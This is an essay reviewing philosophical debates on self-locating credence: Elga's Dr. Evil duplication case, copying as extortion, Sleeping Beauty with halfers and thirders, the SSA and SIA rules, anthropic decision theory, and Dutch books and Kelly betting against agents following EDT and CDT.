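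When Al wakes, his credence in heads should be 10 per cent, because he knows the chance and has learned nothing about the toss. If he then learns that he is Al, it should stay at 10 per cent, because the coin did not affect who he is. Elga's third claim, the controversial one, is that Al's credence in heads should still be 10 per cent if he learns instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

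The rest is algebra. Let a be Al's credence that he is Al. By the first two claims, "heads, and I am Al" has credence 0.1a, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has credence 0.9(1 − a). The third claim then says that

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1,

which is true only if a is one half.

Elga supports the third claim with another case. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but wake only Al if it lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, and put the other man into a coma. Whoever wakes has exactly the information in the third claim. Al went to sleep with a credence of 10 per cent in heads, and Elga says he has neither gained nor lost any evidence about the toss since then. Whoever wakes can't conclude from his memories of being Al that the coin landed heads, as an objector might suggest, because the duplicate would have the same memories and could reason the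 same way after tails. Al knew all along that somebody would wake with these memories.

### Is the argument circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo reply in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2022) that Al's evidence has changed. He went to sleep certain that he was Al, but he wakes up unsure, and whether he is Al now depends on the coin. If his starting credence in being Al is 90 per cent, the formula raises his credence in heads from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, as it should, because Al wakes only after heads. Any other starting credence also gives a consistent answer. His credence in heads stays at 10 per cent only if his starting credence in being Al is 50 per cent, which is the figure Elga set out to prove.

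Jones and Müller make a similar point by replacing the two identities with winning and losing a lottery. Someone who learns that either the coin landed heads and she won, or it landed tails and she lost, should be almost certain that it landed tails, even though the coin and the lottery are unrelated. Elga's argument therefore needs the further intuition that Al and the duplicate are on an equal footing. Jones and Müller do not say whether it is convincing.

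Elga suggested to Azhar and his colleagues that the third claim could be assumed without argument if it seems plausible to people who have not already accepted indifference. They agreed that this would remove the circularity, but they do not find the claim independently plausible. They still consider equal credences a reasonable default when Al has no reason to favour either identity, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender.

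In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) rejects even the default. He distinguishes risk, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where we don't. A roulette player faces risk. Weatherson thinks Al faces uncertainty about who he is, because Al has no evidence that could support a particular probability. Symmetry requires Al to take the same attitude to both possibilities, but that attitude could be a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8 for each.

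Weatherson then explains how the coin toss can become uncertain too. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. Before the race, her credence that the die landed on 2 is one sixth. When she hears Mack celebrating a win, she learns that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her belief about the die becomes as vague as her belief about the horse. In the same way, when Al wakes in the version with the coma, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. He has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at exactly 10 per cent.

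These criticisms show that Elga has not derived the credence of one half from anything more basic, but they help Dr. Evil less. Suppose his credence in being Dup ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.2, refusing is slightly better than surrendering, with an expected loss of 20 against 24. At 0.8, it is much worse, with 80 against 6. If he is cautious, he would still surrender. To be confident in refusing, he needs to be fairly sure that he is not Dup, which requires a bias towards being the original.

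On some theories of evidence, the real Dr. Evil could have evidence that Dup lacks. Weatherson mentions Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what he knows, and Dr. Evil might know that he is on the Moon. Weatherson doesn't rely on this view, since Elga would reject it. It would also do little to help Dup, who would be just as confident that he is on the Moon and would be tortured as a result.

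Bias is also attractive because indifference can lead to scepticism. Some cosmological models predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance with false memories that match ours, and indifference seems to imply that each of us is probably one of them. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, find that bias helps against this kind of scepticism but creates puzzles about deferring to known chances. The Al who is 50 per cent confident in heads, when he knows the chance was 10 per cent, seems to be an example. Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, still defends the indifference principle. He answers several earlier criticisms, argues that the existing formulations are ambiguous, and defends a more precise one.

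### Extortion by copying

If Dr. Evil accepts indifference, the PDF can raise q by making more duplicates. With n of them, all under the same threat, q is n/(n + 1), and he surrenders if

nT > S.

The threat to each duplicate can therefore be very mild. If surrendering is 30 times as bad for Dr. Evil as a pinprick, the PDF can make him surrender by threatening 31 duplicates with a pinprick each. If surrendering is a million times as bad, it needs just over a million duplicates. The PDF never has to get near the battlestation, and if Dr. Evil gives in, it doesn't have to hurt anybody. Its main task is making the copies, which could take very few resources if the agent is a program.

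Elga noticed that Dr. Evil could protect himself by the same method. He could fill his battlestation with brains in vats, each in the same subjective state as him, and arrange for them to be tortured if they surrender. If there are m of these brains, and the torture of each also has disutility T, he should surrender only if nT > S + mT. If T is 1 and S is 30, he should surrender when there are a hundred duplicates, but not if he has installed 200 brains. The PDF can respond with a thousand duplicates, and Dr. Evil with a million more brains. Elga admits that he is uncomfortable with the fate of the Earth possibly depending on this "brain race".

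Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't rule out being one of the brains just because he remembers installing them, since they would have the same memory. The memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil installed the brains, but not that the person remembering it is Dr. Evil.

Weatherson imagines that Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and writes a serial number on each left leg in invisible ink. If she gives the same credence to having each number, that credence must be zero, yet she is certain that she has some number. Her credences then violate countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable set of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some respected theorists reject that rule, so Weatherson does not consider the case a refutation.

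It does make Morgan easy to exploit. Dr. Evil has also made her immortal, and every 50 years he wipes her memory and writes the number of wipes on her right leg. If she learns the left number, she becomes certain that the right number is larger, because infinitely many possible right numbers are larger and only finitely many are not. If she learns the right number instead, she becomes certain that the left one is at least as large. A trickster can sell her a ticket that pays €1 if the left number is at least as large as the right, reveal the left number, and buy the ticket back for half the price. If she won't pay anything for that ticket, he can sell her the opposite one and reveal the right number. Weatherson doubts that this proves her beliefs irrational, because clever tricksters can exploit almost any agent who faces infinitely many possibilities and has no upper limit on how much it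 can value an outcome.

His own view also limits extortion by finite copying. Suppose Dr. Evil's credence in being the original covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and he always guards against the worst case. The worst that can happen to him is T if he refuses and S if he surrenders, so he surrenders only if T is greater than S. The number of duplicates doesn't affect this comparison, so he would surrender if one duplicate were threatened with torture but not if a million were threatened with pinpricks.

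### Refusing in advance

Dr. Evil might try to remove the PDF's motive by becoming known as someone who always refuses. If the PDF would still go ahead with probability r, then with the original values of 100 and 30, the two men together lose 100r on average by refusing and 30 by giving in. The policy is better for them as a pair if r is below 0.3.

Sticking to it is difficult. Suppose Dr. Evil hears of the plan at breakfast, before the PDF has copied him. He is certain that he will stay on the Moon, and he does not regard Dup as a future self, so he wants to refuse. Once he has read the letter, he wants to surrender. A locksmith can profit from this change. At breakfast Dr. Evil pays 20 for a lock that will prevent him from surrendering, because he thinks it will save him 30. When the letter arrives, he pays another 20 for the key, because surrendering now has an expected cost of 15 and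 staying locked in has an expected cost of 50. (In the laboratory, an actor sells Dup the same key.) The real Dr. Evil has spent 40 and surrenders anyway. If he had foreseen at breakfast that he would buy the key, he would have chosen a lock that could not be opened.

Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* discusses this kind of instability. In an example from the comments, an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to give the other two units. But if the copy is also an egoist, it will take the one unit for itself. An egoist who expects to be copied therefore has a reason to change its values first.

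In one stable design on Dai's list, the agent's goals contain a fixed description of the agent from the start. If Dr. Evil's goal were "spare the man who was born in such a place and now lives on the Moon", he would refuse at breakfast and again after reading the letter. He would do so however many duplicates the PDF made and whatever his credence in being Dup. But Dup would have the same goal, so he would accept torture to protect another man's battlestation, which is closer to devotion than to selfishness. As Dai points out, people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains, so human selfishness can't have started out this way.

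*When to take one box, when to take two* considers a different escape for a simulated player who cares only about its own fate. The player can assume that it is real, because its choice won't affect what happens to it if it is a simulation. This doesn't help Dr. Evil, because the PDF has made Dup's fate depend on Dup's choice.

### What does "spare me" ask for?

Ordinarily, a selfish person doesn't have to say whether he cares about his body, his state of mind or whoever he happens to be, because they all belong to one man. After the duplication they no longer do, so he has to say which he cares about. The table uses the original losses and one duplicate.

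| Meaning of "spare me" | Cost of refusing | Cost of surrendering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the man on the Moon | 0 | 30 | Refuse |
| Spare everyone in my present state | 100 | 30 | Surrender |
| Spare whichever of them I am | 100q | 30(1 − q) | Depends on q |

The measure plays a role only under the third meaning. Under the second, extortion by copying still works, but it is ordinary hostage-taking, because each new duplicate is another person Dr. Evil cares about. It therefore matters whether the third meaning is really a separate goal. Adlam would say that q merely represents how much the reader cares about each man. A reader with a credence of 0.1 in being Dup makes the same choice as one who is certain of all the facts and cares nine times as much about the man on the Moon as about Dup.

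The two readers seem to differ once they learn where they are. Suppose each opens the door, sees the laboratory, and can either take one unit of pleasure for himself or give two to the man on the Moon. The selfish reader now knows that he is Dup and takes the one unit, while the reader with fixed concerns gives the other man two. So the wish to "spare whichever of them I am" cannot be just a fixed list of weights.

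But the list could change. Another of Dai's designs at first cares about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. While the door is closed, this agent cares about both readers of the letter, so it surrenders. When it opens the door and sees the laboratory, it stops caring about the man on the Moon and takes the one unit. In both choices it acts like a selfish man who began with a credence of one half, but it never needs a credence about who it is. Like the egoist, it is unstable, because it would rather keep its present concerns than let the next observation change them.

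When Dr. Evil says "me", there may be only one man he could mean. Tappenden (2017), in *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, defends the possibility that brains with the same structure share a single mind. In his version the philosophers make two duplicates, so until a door opens there is one Dr. Evil with three bodies. He then divides into a man who sees the Moon, with one body, and a man who sees the Earth, with two. Tappenden still gives seeing the Earth a credence of 2/3, by treating the proportions of bodies as if they were objective probabilities. But on this view Dr. Evil isn't ignorant of who he is. He knows that he will be the man who sees the Moon and that he will be the man who sees the Earth, although Tappenden denies that anyone becomes two people. The 2/3 therefore cannot be his credence that he is a duplicate. If he uses it to decide whether to surrender, he needs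 a reason to give a successor with two bodies twice the weight of a successor with one.

On the more usual view there are two minds, and "me" is no more ambiguous than usual, because each man uses it to mean himself. But then the two men have different goals, which they express in the same words, and neither knows which goal is his own. If we identify a goal by the words "spare me", Dr. Evil's goal stays the same while q changes his choice, and the measure passes the test of idleness. If we identify it by the person he wants to spare, q is his credence about which goal he has. Dr. Evil then surrenders because he thinks his goal may be to spare Dup, although he doesn't care about Dup at all.

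## Freya, Wigner and copies whose number depends on a coin

Dr. Evil could work out how many duplicates he had. If a coin toss determines the number of copies instead, a copy that wakes up doesn't know which one it is or how the coin landed, and the two questions are hard to separate. Elga's principle of indifference doesn't answer them by itself, because it applies only to positions within one possible world, and here the number of positions differs between possible worlds.

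The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every waking seems the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

David Lewis and other "halfers" answer one half. Lewis argues that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking teaches her nothing about the coin. Elga and other "thirders" answer one third. Elga argues that a Monday waking after tails and a Tuesday waking after tails deserve equal credence, because they are indistinguishable positions in the same world. He also argues that if Beauty learned it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers need not toss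 the coin until Monday night. The three possible wakings therefore deserve equal credence, and only one of them follows heads.

### Freya's ticket and Wigner's

Jones and Müller replace the drug with copying and add a second bettor. Freya and Wigner fall asleep, and a machine makes N copies of the pair, one for each of N identical laboratories. An operator tosses a fair coin in each laboratory. If it lands heads, the machine duplicates that laboratory's Freya again, but not its Wigner. Heads leads to the extra copy here, whereas tails leads to the extra awakening in Beauty's case. Everyone then wakes, and no Freya can tell whether there is another Freya nearby. A bookmaker offers each person a ticket that pays $1 if the coin in that laboratory landed heads. The ticket costs, say, 66 cents, slightly less than two thirds of a dollar.

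Suppose there are 1,000 laboratories and half the coins land heads.

| | After heads | After tails | Total if every copy buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freya | 1,000 copies gain $0.34 | 500 copies lose $0.66 | +$10 |
| Wigner | 500 copies gain $0.34 | 500 copies lose $0.66 | −$160 |

Jones and Müller conclude that Freya should buy the ticket and Wigner should not. Freya's copies would break even at two thirds of a dollar and Wigner's at 50 cents, so her credence in tails should be 1/3 and his should be 1/2. If heads produced M Freyas instead of two, her credence in tails would be 1/(M + 1). With enough copies she would be almost certain of heads, while Wigner's credence would still be 1/2.

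With 1,000 laboratories, it hardly matters whether the Freyas care about their total winnings or their average. There will almost certainly be about 1,500 of them, so a policy that raises one raises the other. With a single laboratory, a policy can raise the total while lowering the average. Heads produces two Freyas who gain 34 cents each, and tails produces one who loses 66 cents. The expected total is ½ × $0.68 − ½ × $0.66 = +$0.01, but the expected average is ½ × $0.34 − ½ × $0.66 = −$0.16, the same as for Wigner. A conclusion about many laboratories therefore doesn't apply to a single one without further argument.

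### From many laboratories to one

For the argument, Jones and Müller make an assumption they call "no update on irrelevant information". Suppose Freya knows that she is one of several identical copies who will all go through the same procedure independently. Then telling her which copy she is should not change her predictions about what she will observe.

They use it to derive a general rule. Let a random process have outcome i with chance pᵢ, and suppose that outcome i leads to mᵢ copies of Freya. Start with a large number N of Freyas, each going through the process separately. About Npᵢ of them get outcome i, so about mᵢNpᵢ copies see it. The principle of indifference tells Freya to give every copy the same credence, which makes the probability of seeing outcome i

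P(i) = mᵢpᵢ / (m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + … + mₙpₙ).

N has cancelled. Now suppose that before the process begins, somebody tells each Freya which of the N she is. The assumption about irrelevant information implies that her probabilities stay the same. But a Freya who knows that she is in laboratory 17 seems to face just one process, starting from one copy. So the probability of an outcome is proportional to mᵢpᵢ even if there was only one laboratory. For the coin, heads has weight 2 × ½ and tails has weight 1 × ½, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

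Jones and Müller check that the rule is consistent when there are a few laboratories. With two, the chances of no heads, one and two are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the numbers of Freyas are 2, 3 and 4. Multiplying each chance by the number of Freyas and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 gives Freya probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 for the three cases. Her probability of being in a laboratory with heads is 0 if there are no heads, 2/3 if there is one and 1 if there are two. Her overall probability of being in a laboratory with heads is therefore ½ × 2/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, as before.

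The rule goes further than thirders usually do. Elga's Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and changes it only when she wakes. Under the rule, the Freya in laboratory 17 should expect heads with a probability of 2/3 before anyone has tossed the fair coin. It seems to follow that she could improve her odds by arranging to be copied.

It also makes her disagree with Wigner. Suppose there is one laboratory, and heads produces 99 Freyas. Freya is 99 per cent confident of heads and Wigner is 50 per cent confident, although they know the same facts about the coin and use the same theory. Jones and Müller compare this with a principle of probabilistic consistency, which allows one agent to become "pretty sure" of something if she is certain that another agent, with the same theory and the same knowledge of the world, is pretty sure of it. They state in Theorem 1 that the principle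 of indifference, the assumption about irrelevant information and probabilistic consistency cannot all hold in this experiment. They see this result as a classical relative of Frauchiger and Renner's quantum puzzle, and as a case of "Restriction A", the inability of a physical theory to give a joint probability distribution for what all the agents observe.

The disagreement is less alarming if we look at the bets. Suppose Wigner becomes the bookmaker in the version with two Freyas after heads, and sells every Freya in his laboratory a 66-cent ticket that pays a dollar on heads. After heads he sells two tickets and loses 68 cents, and after tails he sells one and gains 66. On average he loses a cent, so he should charge at least two thirds of a dollar. He can work this out while remaining 50 per cent confident of heads, because heads doubles the number of tickets he sells. The price at which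 Freya's copies break even is therefore weak evidence about what any of them should believe.

### Two rules for credence

Most of the literature uses two general rules, which Armstrong defines. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer keeps the ordinary chance of each possible world and treats herself as randomly chosen from the observers in it. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as randomly chosen from all the observers she might be, across every possible world, with the worlds still weighted by their chances. SIA therefore multiplies each world's chance by the number of such observers in it, as Jones and Müller's rule does.

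| Beauty's credence on waking | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |

SSA also needs a reference class, the group of observers from which one counts as a random draw. Suppose Freya's reference class contains the Freyas in every laboratory. With one laboratory, SSA gives heads a credence of 1/2 when she wakes. With two, it gives ½ × 2/3 + ¼ × 1 = 7/12, and as the number of laboratories grows it approaches 2/3. Telling her which numbered laboratory she is in doesn't change these figures, because the laboratories are all alike. So if Freya follows SSA, she can agree that her laboratory's number is irrelevant and still deny the rule for a single laboratory. She rejects the idea that the other laboratories stop mattering once she knows which one she is in, which Jones and Müller's derivation also seems to need.

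SSA also has an awkward consequence for Beauty. If she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises, using the values in the table, to ½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Some halfers, known as double halfers, avoid this by keeping her credence at one half after she learns the day.

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against Lewis's position by supposing that Beauty has dreams. While she is dreaming, her credence in heads is one half. When she wakes, she learns that the researchers have woken her today, and her credence in heads falls. For example, if she gives a quarter to each combination of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday while dreaming, waking rules out heads with Tuesday and leaves heads with one third. Ackermans uses only principles that Lewisian halfers accept to show that the credence falls below one half, and adds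 two assumptions about the dreaming credences to reach one third.

### A price without a credence

Armstrong asks what Beauty should pay for a coupon, rather than what her credence should be. Each time she wakes, somebody offers her a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, the outcome with two wakings. On Sunday she can already work out what she wants her later selves to do. They can't tell the wakings apart, so after tails they will buy either both times or not at all.

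If she wants the total to be as large as possible, buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so they should buy at any price below £2/3. If she treats her wakings as separate people and cares about the average they receive, buying is worth

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x,

so they should buy only below £½. The probability of tails is one half in both calculations. The first Beauty bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, but the only difference between them is in what they want.

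This depends on Armstrong's principle that an agent can commit herself to a later decision, provided that her later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. In one variant, a machine creates one person or two depending on the coin, so there is no Sunday Beauty to make the commitment. Armstrong adds a principle that how a situation came about is irrelevant if the choices, chances and consequences are the same. To support it, he imagines that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday and that somebody offers to sell her those memories back for long enough to make the decision. She has no reason to buy them, since they contain nothing that would help her decide.

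Selfish copies need a third principle, because each of them wants the money for herself. Under this principle, agents should choose alike in two situations if both offer the same linked decisions and give each agent the same utilities. Armstrong admits that a causal theorist could object to treating the decisions as linked, and replies that all selfish agents would want every copy to follow the principle. He then distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. Suppose the machine creates either Beauty or Snow White after heads, with equal chances, and both after tails. A physically selfish Beauty values only Beauty. A psychologically selfish Beauty does the same after tails, but after heads she values whichever of the two exists, because that person is psychologically identical to her.

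| Outcome | Chance | Total | Average | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Buys below | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

As in the Dr. Evil case, calling a person selfish does not determine their choice until we know whom the selfish person cares about. Armstrong thinks this shows that selfishness is not a stable concept, since agents who could change their definition of it would have a reason to do so.

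Armstrong's approach also explains why SSA is so sensitive to the reference class. A change that looks arbitrary in Beauty's beliefs is easy to understand as a change in whom she cares about. Suppose she cares about the average welfare of a population that includes k other people who never see a coupon. The most she will pay for a coupon is then 2(1 + k)/(4 + 3k), which is 50 pence if there is nobody else, about 57 pence if there is one other person, and close to 67 pence if there are a hundred. Armstrong calls this closely analogous to what happens under SSA when the reference class grows. In fact, the same formula gives Beauty's credence in tails under SSA if she adds those k people to her reference class and then learns that she is one of the people in the experiment.

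Armstrong extends the method to non-identical agents using what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking restricts the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach, and it is self-confirming if their believing it makes it true. For identical copies, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming but "we will decide differently" is not. Suppose that the copies share one cause, and that each has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence extra because she likes its colour. They can still rely on deciding alike if the price is below £2/3 or above £2/3 plus 5 pence. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory looks for such linkings, adopts them with anyone who will do the same, and maximises expected utility using the ordinary chances. The method can still work when there are infinitely many observers, provided that utilities are bounded or there are finitely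 many options, whereas SIA breaks down if even the expected number of observers is infinite.

For such an agent, switching from SSA to SIA changes nothing, because neither rule enters the calculation. The measure over copies is idle.

### Who is responsible for the coupons?

An agent who uses a self-locating credence has to decide how much of the copies' joint decision to credit to herself. Armstrong (2016), in *Anthropics*, argues that writers on self-location overemphasize probabilities and neglect other factors, such as whether the copies see their decisions as linked. Each copy counts everything the joint decision brings about under total responsibility, and an equal share of it under divided responsibility.

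Suppose a world has a chance of p and contains n copies, and their joint decision produces a value of V there. With SSA and total responsibility, the world contributes p × V to the value of the decision. With SIA and divided responsibility, it contributes

(np/C) × (V/n) = pV/C,

where C is the sum of np over all the worlds. Dividing by the same positive number everywhere makes no difference to which option is best, so the two methods always recommend the same bets. The commenter who defended a credence of 0.91 for Dai's prisoners relied on a special case of this.

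The other two combinations count the number of copies twice or not at all. The table gives the highest price Beauty would pay for the coupon if she wants to maximize the total.

| | Total responsibility | Divided responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | £2/3 | £1/2 |
| SIA | £4/5 | £2/3 |

As with the charity button, an EDT agent counts what both copies do and a CDT agent counts only what one does, so EDT amounts to total responsibility and CDT to divided responsibility. On Sunday, Beauty would want her later selves to pay up to £2/3, so an EDT thirder will pay too much and a CDT halfer will refuse some good offers.

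### Betting against Beauty

A bookmaker can exploit both mistakes. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) describes the best-known Dutch book, which Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. Each time she wakes, she accepts another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer considers each bet fair, and a small added payment makes her prefer to accept it. She ends up $5 poorer either way, because on heads she loses $15 and wins $10, and on tails she wins $15 and loses $10 twice.

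This works only if she follows CDT. A halfer who follows EDT reasons that after tails she will lose the $10 twice, so she values the waking bet at ½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5 and turns it down. The philosopher Rachael Briggs showed that thirders, by contrast, can be exploited if they follow EDT. On Sunday Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, she is offered a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. An EDT thirder values the waking bet at 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = 0, so she accepts it if a sweetener is added, and again she loses $5 either way.

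The bookmaker must not rely on knowing something that Beauty doesn't. He could beat a thirder by offering her a second bet on Mondays only, but if she knew his plan, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday, return to a credence of one half and refuse the bet. Hitchcock's bookmaker doesn't have this advantage, because he sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty, with the same loss of memory.

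Briggs also proved that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are both safe from Dutch books, provided that Beauty has the same information at every waking. If world W has chance P(W) and contains N(W) wakings, and the bet pays X(W) each time, both kinds of agent accept when the sum of

P(W) × N(W) × X(W)

over all the worlds is positive. The thirder gets the factor N(W) from her credence, and the halfer gets it from counting all the bets she makes. It is also the sum that Beauty would have calculated on Sunday if she had been choosing a policy.

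So Hitchcock's argument counts against halfers only if CDT is the right theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that halfers need not be irrational even if they are open to a Dutch book. Milano defends thirders in *Bayesian Beauty*, arguing that their answer satisfies the standard principles of rationality when the problem is represented correctly, and that this is why they escape Dutch books over time.

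Conitzer's own Dutch book against EDT works on both halfers and thirders. Beauty now always wakes on both days, and two coins determine the colour of her room. The first makes Monday's room white or black. The second makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's. Before the experiment, she can pay $20 for a ticket that returns $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Then, whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket that returns $33 if the second coin lands "opposite".

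| Monday and Tuesday | Chance | First ticket | Tickets bought on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | 1/4 | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |
| White, black | 1/4 | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |
| Black, white | 1/4 | −$20 | +$9 and +$9 | −$2 |
| Black, grey | 1/4 | +$22 | −$24 | −$2 |

The first ticket has an expected value of $1, so she buys it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three of the four rows contain exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders both give each of those rows a credence of 1/3, and "opposite" gets 2/3. White and black are symmetric in the experiment, so if she follows EDT, she treats her decision in the white room as strong evidence of her decision in the black one. Buying then seems to be worth 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = +$4, so she buys and is sure to lose $2 overall. A causal theorist counts only the ticket in front of her, gets 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2,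 and refuses.

Conitzer explains the result as two mistakes that normally cancel. From a CDT thirder's point of view, an evidential theorist wrongly counts an act once for every similar position, and a halfer wrongly gives no extra credence to worlds with several indistinguishable positions. In the original problem, the similar positions are also indistinguishable, so the mistakes cancel. Here, the white and black rooms are similar enough to link Beauty's decisions, but she can tell them apart, so nothing offsets the first mistake. Beauty could avoid the result by denying that her decision in a white room is evidence of what she would do in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, especially if a brain scan has shown that the room's colour doesn't influence her decisions.

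The same trick works on two copies with perfect memories. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in the white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in the black room. They cannot communicate, but they share a bank account and both want to increase its balance. If each follows EDT and expects the other to choose as she does, they will buy all the tickets and lose $2 together. Conitzer concedes that it is less clear whether a sure loss shared between two agents makes them irrational. Rational players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also end up worse off than they needed to be, but unlike the two Beauties, they have different goals.

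An agent who ranks policies avoids the loss without using any self-locating credence. Before the experiment, the plan of buying a ticket every time it wakes in a white or black room has an expected value of ½ × $18 − ½ × $24 = −$3, so the agent rejects it.

### Betting a fraction of one's wealth

All these calculations assume that Beauty maximises expected money. *Sleeping Kelly* rejects that assumption for someone who repeats the experiment and carries her winnings forward. If she may stake any fraction of her wealth on tails at even odds each time she wakes, she maximises her expected money by staking everything. She would quadruple her money after tails and lose it all after heads, so in a long series she would be certain to go bankrupt.

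The paper recommends maximising the growth rate instead. If she stakes a fraction b at each waking, one experiment with heads and one with tails multiply her wealth by

(1 − b)(1 + b)².

This is largest when b is 1/3, which raises her wealth by about 18.5 per cent over the two experiments. She can arrive at b = 1/3 on Sunday by using a probability of one half and counting both bets after tails, or on waking as a thirder who considers one bet at a time. In both cases she maximises log(1 − b) + 2 log(1 + b), up to a constant factor.

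A thirder who accepts only bets that increase her growth rate is safe from Dutch books. If she accepts both the Sunday bet and the waking bet, her wealth is multiplied by one factor after heads and another after tails, and the product of the two is more than one, so she can't lose in both cases. A halfer who judges the waking bet on its own can still lose in both. Suppose the Sunday bet doubles her wealth on tails and takes a little over a third of it on heads, while the waking bet adds half on heads and takes a little under a third on tails. She accepts both, and because she takes the waking bet twice after tails, she ends up slightly poorer after heads and about a ninth poorer after tails. If she counted the waking bet twice after tails, as she would on Sunday, she would refuse it without changing her credence. The Kelly rule therefore doesn't favour thirders over halfers until we decide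 how many bets an agent should take into account at each waking.

The recommended stake also depends on the copies betting in sequence. If tails produces two copies who bet at the same time from one shared account, their winnings add instead of compounding. The best stake b then maximises (1 − b)(1 + 2b), which gives a quarter of the account.

### Must a belief pay its way?

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay posted on LessWrong, objects to choosing credences by the bets they lead to. It defends people who follow EDT and also update by SIA, or by SSA with a broad reference class, even though Briggs's and Conitzer's bookmakers can take money from them. It calls the opposing view pragmatism, which says that one should hold an updating rule only if one acts on it and the resulting acts look rational. The essay maintains that beliefs are more basic than acts, and that an agent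 should form her beliefs by principles she finds convincing on reflection, then do whatever looks best in light of them.

According to the essay, if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will see that the two bets together lose money and commit to taking only the first. If she cannot, she wakes believing that tails is likely enough to make the second bet a good one. She is no longer in the position she was in on Sunday, so in the essay's view she has no reason to choose as if she were. By the essay's own account, the rule for updating makes no difference for an agent who always follows the policy that looked best beforehand.

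The essay's best argument is that beliefs shouldn't have to depend on values. Briggs's results imply that Beauty should be a thirder if CDT is right and a halfer if EDT is right. The essay calls it "bizarrely ad hoc" that someone undecided between the two theories would have to adjust her opinion about the coin to suit her opinion about rational choice, and adjust it again if she became less altruistic towards her other selves.

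Refusing to update doesn't guarantee good bets either. In one of the essay's examples, God picks one of ten people at random and tosses a fair coin. After heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and after tails all ten do. Everyone in red may then take a deal that, for example, pays $5 after heads and costs $1 after tails. Someone whose credence in heads stays at one half when she sees her jacket, and who cares only about her own money, values the deal at ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = +$2. But before the toss she had only a one-in-ten chance of getting a jacket after heads, so a policy of accepting was worth ½ × 1/10 × $5 − ½ × $1 = −$0.25 to her.

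For a positive case, the essay breaks down the probability of one's evidence in a given world:

P(my evidence) = P(I exist) × (observers with that evidence ÷ all observers).

If one was bound to exist in any suitable world, the first factor is 1 and the formula gives SSA. If one was more likely to exist the more observers there were, the first factor cancels the total number of observers and the formula gives SIA. The choice between SSA and SIA therefore depends on the answer to "How likely was I to exist?", which the essay itself calls a strange quantity.

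No record of successes and failures could settle that question. As with the five sleepers, the most accurate credence depends on how we combine the scores. It is 1/3 if we add up the squared errors from every waking, and 1/2 if we average them within each experiment. Armstrong similarly points out that a well-calibrated estimator is wrong about half of her even-odds judgements, but that we still have to say whether this means half of the occasions on which she judges or half of the trials. This does not refute the defence of updating, which does not rely on a track record, but it means the thirder and the halfer can appeal only to how plausible they find their principles.

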